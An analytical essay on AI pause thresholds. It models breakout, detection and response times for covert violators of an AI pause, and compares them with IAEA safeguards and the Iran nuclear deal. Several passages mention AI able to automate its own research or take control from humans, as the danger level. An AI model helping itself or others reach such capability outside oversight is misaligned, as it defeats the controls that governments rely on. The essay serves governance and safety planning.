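# How far below dangerous AI capabilities a pause threshold should be set so that covert violators are caught in time

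## What a pause threshold is, and the argument for leaving a margin

A pause threshold is the limit that AI developers may not pass during a pause on AI development. It can apply to what a model can do or to the computing power used to make it. Developers may keep working below the threshold, and may run, sell and adapt the models they have, but they must stop work above it until the parties to the pause lift or move the limit.

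A government choosing a pause threshold has to consider how long a violator would need to get from the permitted AI to something dangerous, as well as how safe the permitted AI is. If the threshold is just below the point where AI becomes dangerous, a permitted model could be harmless but need little further development to become dangerous. This does not matter while every developer obeys the rule, but if one secretly breaks it, others may not have time to notice and intervene.

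Where to set a pause threshold became a practical question in 2026. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level, so someone has to specify that level. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one yet knew how pacing would work in practice. Leicht is sceptical of an outright pause, the extreme case of pacing, in which developers may not build AIs above the specified level at all.

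### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest threshold is a freeze at the current frontier. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version for a single company, which stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research, and defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. A freeze doesn't require anyone to measure danger, so the threshold is set wherever the technology stands at the time, which may be far from danger or very close to it.

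A capability threshold is more direct, because it bans any AI that can do a specified dangerous thing. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when they find them. In the strictest of its four versions, the law requires this. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before training it, so the test comes after the model exists. If the pause starts only when testers find a dangerous capability, it leaves no margin. The tests are also imprecise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the results considerably. It also reports that success on a test is hard to interpret, since a model that answers questions about biology cannot necessarily help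 a novice make a weapon. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that a test for known dangers cannot detect failures nobody has thought of.

Because of these problems, most proposals use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More compute tends to give a more capable model, and a developer can count the operations before the run starts. The chips come from a concentrated supply chain, which makes compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues quote. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Most proposals for international treaties set lower thresholds. Those that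 Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and they differ in what happens above the threshold. One draft treaty would confine training above 10^23 FLOP to a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10^25. Regulators would have to keep revising any such threshold, because better methods get more capability from the same compute.

The fourth kind of threshold limits the chips that anyone may hold. This restricts how fast a developer can train, whereas a cap on training compute restricts the total computation in a run. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite regulatory figures of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster and 10^25 operations for a single training run. At full speed, a cluster of that size would complete such a run in about 28 hours, and one a hundredth as large would need nearly four months. A chip limit therefore slows even a developer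 who ignores every other rule, provided that the limit holds. Different kinds of threshold can also be combined. In the regime that Barnett analyses, states prohibit training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the threshold obsolete.

### Rogue actors, danger levels and the clock

In this debate, a rogue actor is a state, company or group that secretly develops AI beyond the pause threshold, and a covert project is the hidden programme it runs. A ministry with its own data centres and a small group with smuggled chips both count as rogue actors, but a threshold low enough to guard against the small group may be far too high to guard against the ministry.

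The danger level is the capability at which an AI system could itself cause a catastrophe, enable one, or build a successor that does. Barnett counts a system as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause the harm directly, can substantially help to develop a system that can, or could be modified to do either. By that definition, a model that is good at AI research may already have reached the danger level, even if it has never given anyone a harmful answer.

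A pause threshold that leaves years to spare against one danger can leave no margin against another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the stretch of development between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with the inputs Gan assumes, this stretch takes 18 months. If a pause stopped everyone at the first milestone, a rogue actor moving at that speed would still be at least 18 months from superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, but would be more or less able to automate AI research already. Biological weapons do not fit on the same scale, because a model could greatly help someone make one while being poor at AI research, or the reverse.

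Once the danger level is fixed, three lengths of time matter. Breakout time is the time a rogue actor needs to get from what is permitted or available to the danger level. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep that country about a year from a bomb. Detection time runs from the start of the covert project until others have convincing evidence of it. Response time runs from that evidence until they have stopped the project or cancelled its advantage. What is left over is the margin:

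margin = breakout time − detection time − response time

The threshold is safe only if the margin is positive. Suppose a rogue actor starting from a model at the threshold needs twelve months to reach dangerous capabilities, while detecting the project takes seven months and stopping it takes three more. The margin is two months. If the threshold is raised to a somewhat better model that is just as harmless in use, and the rogue actor needs only eight months from there, the margin is minus two months. The rogue actor then reaches dangerous capabilities before it can be stopped.

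The word "convincing" matters in the definition of detection time because the response starts only when there is proof that governments will act on. Krepon (2013), writing about an earlier interim deal with Iran in *How Long an “Interim”?*, judged that a longer breakout time was less valuable for military action than for giving intelligence analysts time to assemble such proof.

### The argument, premise by premise

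The case for a low threshold comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The AI that a pause permits helps to build its successor.
2. So the higher the line, the shorter the final stretch from the line to the danger level.
3. Detecting a covert project and responding to it take time.
4. Nobody can stop a rogue actor that has already reached the danger level.

A pause threshold should therefore depend on how long a violator would need to get from it to dangerous AI (the breakout time), and not only on whether the AI it permits is harmless. Advocates of this reasoning have asked for a breakout time of two to three years.

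**Permitted AI helps to build its successor.** This holds if permitted models are good at AI research and the rogue actor can use them for it unobserved. The evidence for the first condition is fairly strong. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, tracks scores on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI agents can improve an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify). The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% in August 2026. The test covers only one stage of AI development and leaves out the design and training of a large new model, but a covert project might start by improving a downloaded model. The second condition depends on the terms of the pause. A rogue actor gets less help if it can use the best permitted models only through a company's servers, with somebody monitoring its requests, than if it has its own copy.

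Withholding only the newest AI may do little to slow AI progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a 60-day wait to a forecasting model and found that superintelligence arrived about four months later. The delay was short because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind. The finding depends on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. If those are roughly right, a pause threshold set just below the most capable system would leave a rogue actor with AI that is nearly as useful for research.

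**A higher pause threshold leaves less time before AI becomes dangerous.** A developer who starts closer to dangerous capabilities has less progress left to make. The argument is stronger if progress accelerates, because a threshold halfway to danger then leaves much less than half the time. In Gan's model, the pace of progress is research productivity multiplied by the square root of the compute used. Productivity rises tenfold between the two milestones as AI takes over more of the work, so the first half of the distance takes about 15 of the 18 months and the second half about 3.

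Part of that acceleration comes from compute, which doubles every six months in the model. A covert project with a fixed stock of hidden chips would not have that growth. With compute held constant in the same equation, the second half still takes about a quarter of the total time. However, Gan assumes the tenfold gain and presents the numbers as a scenario. If AI research gets harder faster than the AI assistants improve, the second half could take longer than the first. A lower threshold would still leave more time, but the amount would be quite different.

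**Detection and response take time.** Nobody disputes this, but the argument has force only if the two together take about as long as breakout. If inspectors could find a covert project in a week and governments could shut it down in another, even a high threshold would be safe. At the other extreme, if a project could stay hidden for longer than any attainable breakout time, lowering the threshold would not save the pause, which would then depend entirely on keeping chips out of the rogue actor's hands. What inspectors can find also depends on what the project is doing. Carlsmith (2026) notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than compute, and that as algorithms improve, any compute that escapes the controls becomes more potent.

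**A rogue actor that finishes first cannot be stopped afterwards.** The best support for this is that trained models need little hardware and are hard to erase completely. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but according to Barnett it can run on a single cluster of only a few. The trained parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. Even an honest government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

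Even if nobody can delete a model, others may still be able to stop the actor that has it, depending on which danger level is chosen. If the danger level is an AI that can take control from humans, or a released pathogen, reaching it may well be final. If it is automated AI research, catastrophe would come later, and other states may have time to act first. They might strike the data centres or, as Gan considers, restart their own development to recover their position. The premise is therefore weakest where the danger level is lowest. Anyone who sets the danger level at automated AI research out of caution should count the months between that point and disaster as part of the time available.

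If all four premises hold, breakout must take long enough for a covert violator to be caught. This requirement alone doesn't determine where to set the capability threshold, because breakout time also depends on how many chips the rogue actor has. A stricter limit on chips might allow a higher threshold.

Other writers have proposed buffers for reasons unrelated to covert rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a "significant buffer" between the capabilities that a government-led AI project must report and those that trigger a pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because capability tests are imprecise. These buffers protect against surprise and mismeasurement and would be needed even if everyone were honest, so the margin against a rogue actor has to be added to them.

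### The rival view

Others think the pause threshold should be set as close to dangerous capabilities as AI can get while still being safe to use. The most complete proposal of this kind is *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, but the United States and China pause only in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the top human experts.

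The main reason to set the threshold so high is that somebody has to work out how to make superintelligence safe during the pause, and very capable AIs might do much of that work. Carlsmith considers human researchers on the problem "too scarce and slow". The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* made a related argument against pauses in general, that the field made poor progress while it had no capable general models to study. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, reasons similarly that if no global pause is possible, safety-minded companies should wait until the last possible moment to use up their lead over competitors, when they can do safety research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. A low threshold would also forgo whatever medicine, science and income could have come from the stronger models that a higher one permits.

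Supporters of a high line can accept the arithmetic of the margin, including a short breakout time, and try to make detection and response shorter still. *Plan A*, for example, makes all AI research public, and each side accepts that the other could destroy its computing capacity. Supporters can also favour a high line for an international pause without favouring a race towards it in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international deal. The two camps disagree about whether inspectors and governments could reliably act within the time that a line at top-expert level would leave them.

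## Breakout time in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors already base their deadlines for detecting violations on how fast a violator could act. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has to notice if a state diverts material from a civilian reactor or fuel plant to a weapon. It estimates how much material would be enough for a bomb and how long the state would take to turn it into bomb components.

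The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For uranium, it counts only U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Uranium with at least 20% U-235 is classed as highly enriched. The figures below come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001), and the quantities and conversion times are the same in the 2022 edition.

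| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it into bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fresh | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg U-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide and similar compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

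The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state has already built the plants it needs, tested the processes and made every non-nuclear part of the bomb. Even so, the detection goals leave almost no time for a response. For highly enriched uranium metal, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time, so an inspector could meet it and still discover the loss after the state had finished the uranium components. Detection is also uncertain. In 2001 the IAEA planned its sampling to give a 90% chance of noticing missing material where it wanted high assurance, and a 20% chance where it accepted low assurance. Safeguards on this timetable therefore cannot guarantee any time to respond. The IAEA says they are partly meant to deter violations through the risk of early detection.

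The United States has used a broader standard for its own treaties, called "effective verification", under which verification must reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty*, a published talk about the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, separates two questions: how well the United States could detect a breach in time, and whether that is good enough given the risks. The answer to the second question depends on how much the violator would gain. A few hidden missiles change little between states that already have hundreds, but a single bomb would matter a great deal in a state that had none. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, published an argument that the standard must rise when a treaty covers smaller, mobile weapons that are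 easier to conceal. A pause on AI would need a very demanding version of the standard, because one system at the danger level might be enough for a catastrophe.

### How the Iran deal bought a year

The clearest attempt to design an agreement around breakout time is the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, which Iran concluded with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before the negotiations, Iran needed two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association (2024). The American negotiators wanted to lengthen that to a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), Jon Wolfsthal, an official in the Obama administration, later explained that the year was meant to leave time "to generate an international response".

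The deal lengthened breakout time through several caps. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% U-235, a level suited to power reactors, and could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to that level. It also had to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds to 6,104, and could use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015). These were IR-1s, Iran's oldest and weakest model, and the deal restricted research on better ones. By January 2016 Iran had removed 98% of its uranium stockpile and more than 13,000 centrifuges.

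The caps work together because of the way enrichment uses up effort. Engineers measure that effort in separative work units (SWU). SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* (2020) gives the formula:

W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x)

F, P and T are the masses of the uranium fed in, the enriched product and the depleted waste, and each x is the fraction of U-235 in that material. The table applies the formula to a weapons-grade product of 90% U-235, with 0.3% left in the waste. The last column assumes that one bomb takes 25 kg of that product and that each IR-1 delivers 0.8 SWU a year, the average that *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) gives for past production.

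| Starting material | Amount per kg of 90% uranium | Share of the work already done | Time for 5,060 IR-1s to make one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 218 kg | 0% | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 27 kg | 64% | 5 months |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% | 10 days |

Published estimates differ slightly with the assumptions. Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that enriching uranium to 5% takes 71% of the work needed to reach 93%, and enriching it to 60% takes 97%.

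Enriching twice as much uranium to a given level takes twice the work, but the work needed to raise the level falls sharply as enrichment increases. Going from 0.7% to 3.67% covers about 3% of the distance to weapons grade on the percentage scale but takes nearly two-thirds of the effort, because most of the unwanted uranium has to be removed at the beginning. Going from 60% to 90% covers a third of the scale and takes about 2% of the effort. The last stretch is therefore short, as it may be in AI if progress accelerates. This is why a cap at 20% would have left very little breakout time, even though uranium at that level is still unsuitable for a practical bomb.

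The stockpile cap mattered as much as the enrichment cap. With unlimited uranium at 3.67%, the 5,060 permitted centrifuges could have produced a bomb's worth in about five months. But the 300 kg of gas Iran was allowed to keep contains only about 200 kg of uranium, enough for less than a third of a bomb's worth. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium, bringing the total to between 11 and 12 months. Tripling the number of centrifuges would have cut that to about four months. A government could therefore have allowed more centrifuges in return for a smaller stockpile, but only within limits, because even with no stockpile the permitted centrifuges would have needed only 14 months.

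### Breakout and "sneakout"

Nuclear specialists distinguish breakout, a dash to a bomb at sites that inspectors know, from "sneakout", which uses hidden ones. The JCPOA's one-year breakout figure covered only declared sites. The Congressional Research Service notes that it therefore did not fully measure Iran's potential to make weapons, and that the US government thought Iran more likely to use covert facilities. Covert facilities are more attractive because inspectors would almost certainly notice a dash at a known plant, and everyone would know where to aim a response. Lincy and Milhollin point out that no country has made such a dash.

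Sneakout time depends on the machines and material at the hidden site. Lincy and Milhollin assume a plant with 3,000 centrifuges, about as many as Iran built its Fordow plant to hold. Iran built Fordow in secret, and it became public in 2009. Starting from natural uranium, 3,000 of the more advanced IR-2m centrifuges could produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb in four months, and the same number of the even better IR-6 could do it in two and a half. The plant would be about the size of two ice-hockey rinks, and Iran could split it among several buildings. If Iran could divert uranium already enriched to 20% or 60%, the time would fall to days or weeks.

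On the same assumptions, 3,000 IR-1s would take about 20 months. So the deal's restrictions on research into better centrifuges would also have slowed a hidden plant, although the one-year figure did not account for such a plant. Otherwise, the deal relied on monitoring to guard against sneakout. While the deal was working, the IAEA monitored the workshops that made centrifuges and the plants that produced uranium concentrate, so Iran would have struggled to supply a secret site without anyone noticing.

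Breakout time for an AI pause, as defined here, also covers covert violations. A rogue actor that trains a model in an undeclared data centre is attempting what nuclear specialists would call sneakout. Iran's one-year breakout time is a poor benchmark for sneakout because negotiators calculated it for the route that would have been detected most quickly.

### What happened to the year

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. Iran began to exceed the stockpile cap in July 2019 and the enrichment cap about a week later. It was enriching to 20% by January 2021 and to 60% by April. In February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring the deal required. By March 2022 an American official put breakout time at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that it was "probably less than one week".

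Additional centrifuges explain only part of this fall in breakout time. Lincy and Milhollin's figures imply that in May 2025 Iran's main plants could deliver about 47,000 SWU a year, nearly 12 times the capacity of the 5,060 permitted machines. Over the same period, the enrichment work needed for one bomb fell from about 3,900 SWU to about 100, because Iran could start from uranium already enriched to 60%. Starting from this material shortened breakout by a factor about three times as large as the extra capacity did.

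In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and on 28 February 2026 they began attacking Iran again. American assessments of the first campaign differ. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) quotes one government strategy document that describes the nuclear programme as "significantly degraded" by the strikes and another that describes it as "obliterated".

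Inspectors have not returned to Iran's bombed sites. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the IAEA still could not verify Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which should be checked every month under IAEA guidelines. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began in 2025. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

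The danger would remain even if little of the old programme survived. Holdren calculates that a quarter of the 60% stockpile and about 1% of the former centrifuges could yield enough weapons-grade uranium for three bombs in four and a half months. The strikes destroyed or damaged the known plants, but they also ended the inspections that would have shown what was left. Estimates of response time should allow for the possibility that bombing a site stops the work there without showing that the violator cannot continue elsewhere.

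The deal's collapse is weak evidence about whether the centrifuge caps were well set, because the United States withdrew while Iran was complying, and no other cap would have prevented that. By official estimates, the caps had until then kept breakout time at declared sites at a year or more. It is unknown whether a year was long enough to stop a cheat, because no publicly known covert attempt tested it.

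Some of the later trouble came from the deal's design. The caps on capacity and stockpile would have begun to expire in January 2026 even if every party had stayed in the deal, and breakout time would then have shortened. Iran also gained experience with advanced centrifuges, which no agreement could take away. American officials accepted that a return to the original caps would lengthen Iran's breakout time again, but not back to a year. A pause on AI would have the same problem if researchers discovered better training methods during a lapse.

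Iran's breaches after 2019 were also mostly in the open. Foreign governments could follow the rising enrichment levels in IAEA reports for nearly three years while breakout time fell from a year to a week, but they did not manage to restore the caps. This was partly because the United States, which might have led a response, had already left the deal. Still, the failure is a reason to doubt that governments will use whatever time a threshold gives them.

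### From uranium to AI chips

An AI chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because chips produce trained models as centrifuges produce enriched uranium. By this analogy, a cap on chips resembles the cap on centrifuges, and a cap on the capability of permitted models resembles the caps on enrichment and stockpile. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines three types of nuclear agreement and emphasises quick detection and rules that negotiators can update as the technology changes.

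Chip production should be easier to control than centrifuge production, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while several countries can supply the special steels and carbon-fibre rotors that centrifuges need. This helps less with chips that already exist. Iran had roughly 19,000 centrifuges at a few plants when it made the deal, and centrifuges of that kind have almost no use except enriching uranium. Millions of AI chips are already in commercial use for purposes that a pause would permit, and a chip that goes missing from the records can run almost any AI program.

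AI also has no agreed significant quantity. The IAEA can plan around 25 kg of U-235 because physics limits how little uranium will make a bomb. No comparable amount of computation marks the point where a dangerous model becomes possible, and the caps in draft AI treaties differ by a factor of ten thousand. Governments could still agree on a working figure. A proposal in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, would have the parties to an agreement on AI chips decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow.

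The rate of progress is also harder to calculate. Once analysts know the centrifuges and the stockpile, they can work out Iran's breakout time with a formula, and their answers differ by weeks or months. No such formula exists for the distance between a permitted model and the danger level. Gan, whose scenario puts 18 months between automated engineering and top-expert level, also runs the model with 36 months. This uncertainty is a reason to ask for a longer breakout time than the Iran deal did. If planners overestimate breakout time threefold, a three-year target still leaves them one year, while a one-year target leaves four months.

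AI models are also harder to account for than uranium because they can be copied. Iran could ship its uranium abroad, and inspectors could weigh what remained. The IAEA's accounting relies on the stockpile getting lighter if someone steals a bomb's worth of uranium. Copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement can still count chips, but they cannot detect a stolen model by checking what remains.

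A bomb also takes further work after the uranium is ready. Estimates for Iran range from a month to a year, according to Holdren. Much of that work can be done during enrichment, but it may still add some time to act. An AI system that has reached the danger level might need no further work, except perhaps to start running it.

Finally, enriched uranium reduces the enrichment work that remains but does not make the centrifuges any faster. A trained model, however, can help build its successor, so a higher threshold for AI may leave a rogue actor with less work to do and a faster way to do it.

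## How the height of the threshold sets the time a violator needs

Governments planning an AI pause have no equivalent of the formula for uranium enrichment, but they need at least a rough way to estimate how many months a rogue actor would take to get from a given pause threshold to dangerous capabilities.

### The condition

Let L be the pause threshold, T(L) the breakout time from that threshold, D the detection time and R the response time. The threshold is safe if

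T(L) ≥ D + R

The highest safe threshold is the one that leaves just enough time to catch a violator before it reaches dangerous AI capabilities. A lower threshold would give up useful AI for extra time that isn't needed.

That would be enough if governments knew all three quantities. In practice they have to choose a risk they can accept, α, and require that

P(T(L) < D + R) ≤ α

Suppose a government sets the threshold where its best guess of the breakout time equals its best guess of D + R. If it is as likely to have overestimated the margin as underestimated it, the rogue actor has an even chance of finishing first. To bring that chance down to 5%, the government needs a lower threshold, and how much lower depends on how uncertain its estimates are.

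Breakout time and detection time are also linked, because both depend on the project's size. A project with more chips moves faster but is easier to find, and the rogue actor chooses its size. The condition therefore has to hold for every size the actor could choose, since it could hold on average and still fail at one of them.

T(L) is the time a rogue actor would need if it started with its own copy of the best permitted model. This assumption is cautious because an actor starting from a weaker downloaded model would need longer.

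### Gan's law of progress

Calculating T(L) requires an estimate of how fast AI improves at each level of capability. Gan uses this equation:

speed = θ · e^(ρF) · (research compute)^ε

F measures capability. It is 0 for an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 for an AI at top-expert level, meaning it matches or surpasses the best human experts in every field. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The term e^(ρF) represents AI's help with AI research, and Gan sets ρ so that this help makes research ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0. The exponent ε is 1/2, so a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

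Over the 18 months of Gan's scenario, a developer working at full speed increases its compute eightfold, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast. With the added help from AI, progress is 28 times as fast at the end as at the start, so the second half of the range takes only about 3 months.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The published forecasts Gan cites for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. There is also no test that measures F for a real model. The law helps show how the quantities depend on one another, but a government cannot use it to decide which models to permit.

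### A covert project with few chips

The following example uses Gan's equation with simpler, invented numbers. Suppose that compute stays constant and that F = 1 is the danger level. Speed is then proportional to 10^F, and adding up the time for each small step from F to 1 gives

time left ∝ 10^(−F) − 0.1

This is 0.9 at F = 0, so dividing it by 0.9 gives the share of the total time that remains. Suppose also that the leading developer would need 18 months for the whole range, and that a covert project has 1/200 of the leading developer's compute. The square root of 200 is about 14, so the covert project takes about 14 times as long.

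| Pause threshold | Share of the total time left | Time left for the leading developer | Time left for the covert project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18 months | 255 months |
| 0.5 | 24% | 4.3 months | 61 months |
| 0.8 | 6.5% | 1.2 months | 16.5 months |

If detection and response together take 24 months, the highest safe threshold is about 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 is safe and 0.8 is too high.

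Suppose progress is three times as fast as the government believed. The highest safe threshold drops to about 0.45, and with a threshold of 0.73, the covert project would need only 8 months. If the government thinks there is a 10% chance that progress is at least that fast, and will accept a 10% risk of failure, it should choose 0.45 from the start. The leading developer would go from 0.45 to 0.73 in less than three and a half months, so a short delay in starting the pause could use up the whole allowance for error.

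The time a covert project needs also depends on whether it can get more chips. In Gan's scenario, a leading developer whose compute stopped growing would need about 32 months instead of 18. A project with 1/200 of that compute and no new chips would need about 108 months from F = 0.5 and 29 months from F = 0.8. If its stock of chips doubled every six months, it would need about 34 months from F = 0.5 and 17 months from F = 0.8. New chips shorten long projects the most, so a low threshold loses much of its benefit if smuggling continues.

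### Trading chips against capability

In the example with constant compute, the highest safe threshold depends on the time for detection and response, multiplied by the square root of the covert project's share of compute and divided by the leading developer's total time. Cutting the covert project's compute to a quarter therefore has the same effect as halving the time for detection and response. The table lists the highest safe threshold for several combinations, again assuming the leading developer takes 18 months.

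| Covert project's compute, relative to the leading developer's | D + R = 12 months | D + R = 24 months | D + R = 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 1/50 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 1/200 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Advocates of a margin suggest that a pause permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a limit of N chips might give about the same breakout time as one permitting Anthropic's weaker Claude Fable 5 with a limit of 2N. In the numerical example, doubling the covert project's chips makes it 1.4 times as fast, so a government would have to lower the threshold from 0.73 to 0.66, or from 0.50 to 0.39, to keep the same breakout time.

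Gan derives a similar relationship between a paused leader's head start and the time a country needs to catch up secretly. In Gan's example of an agreement, cooperation holds only if the follower would need at least 6.9 months to draw level. To have that much time, the leader needs a head start of 11.6 months if the follower has equal compute, 7.3 months if it has half as much, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. The formula is exact only if the follower learns nothing from the leader. A follower that can copy methods closes part of a wide capability gap quickly, so extra capability gives the leader less time than the formula suggests.

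A chip limit slows a rogue actor only if it reduces the number of chips that actor can use. Capping each company at N chips does little to restrain a government that can seize the chips of ten companies.

The safe threshold also depends on the exponent ε, which nobody has measured well. If ε were 0.3 instead of 0.5, a chip shortage would slow the covert project by a factor of 5 rather than 14, and the highest safe threshold for 24 months would fall from 0.73 to 0.46. The true exponent could also be higher than 0.5, because a project that relies on AI researchers has to run them on the same hidden chips it needs for experiments, and a shortage slows both. Chip limits would then work better than in the table, and the threshold could be higher.

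### Why advocates ask for two to three years

The advocates who want a breakout time of two to three years aim to ensure that the true figure is at least one year. They chose that minimum because institutions are slow, and many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year. They admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The extra one to two years are an allowance for error.

The target therefore combines a judgment that detection and response take no more than 12 months with a judgment that estimates of breakout time could be two or three times too long. If detection and response took 24 months, the same allowance for error would require a target of four to six years.

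In the example with 1/200 of the leading developer's compute, the threshold is 0.64 for a three-year target, 0.73 for a two-year target and 0.85 for a one-year target. These figures are for a danger level of F = 1, but the advocates place the danger level earlier, at AI that can improve itself without human help or that can enable a biological attack. If the danger level were 0.8, the threshold for a two-year breakout would fall from 0.73 to 0.61. If it were close to 0, where AI has only just automated machine-learning engineering, the threshold would be below the range that Gan's law was designed for.

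### Does AI make AI research accelerate?

These calculations all assume that AI research becomes ten times as fast over the range. The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

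METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) on a capability index that combines many benchmarks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

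The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that most of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much real research. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that doubling overall progress requires individual researchers to become ten times as productive. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also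 get harder to find, which raises the estimate to ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, question design and framing, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

A covert project's speed depends on how much of the acceleration would survive without more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, a project that made its labour ten times as productive but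 got no new chips would move only 3.5 times as fast.

Economists call this situation self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps speeding up with a fixed number of people and chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would require each one-point gain on the capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is roughly 9%. By this estimate, AI can speed up research considerably without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. However, the estimate predates METR's assessment, and the gain per point has been rising.

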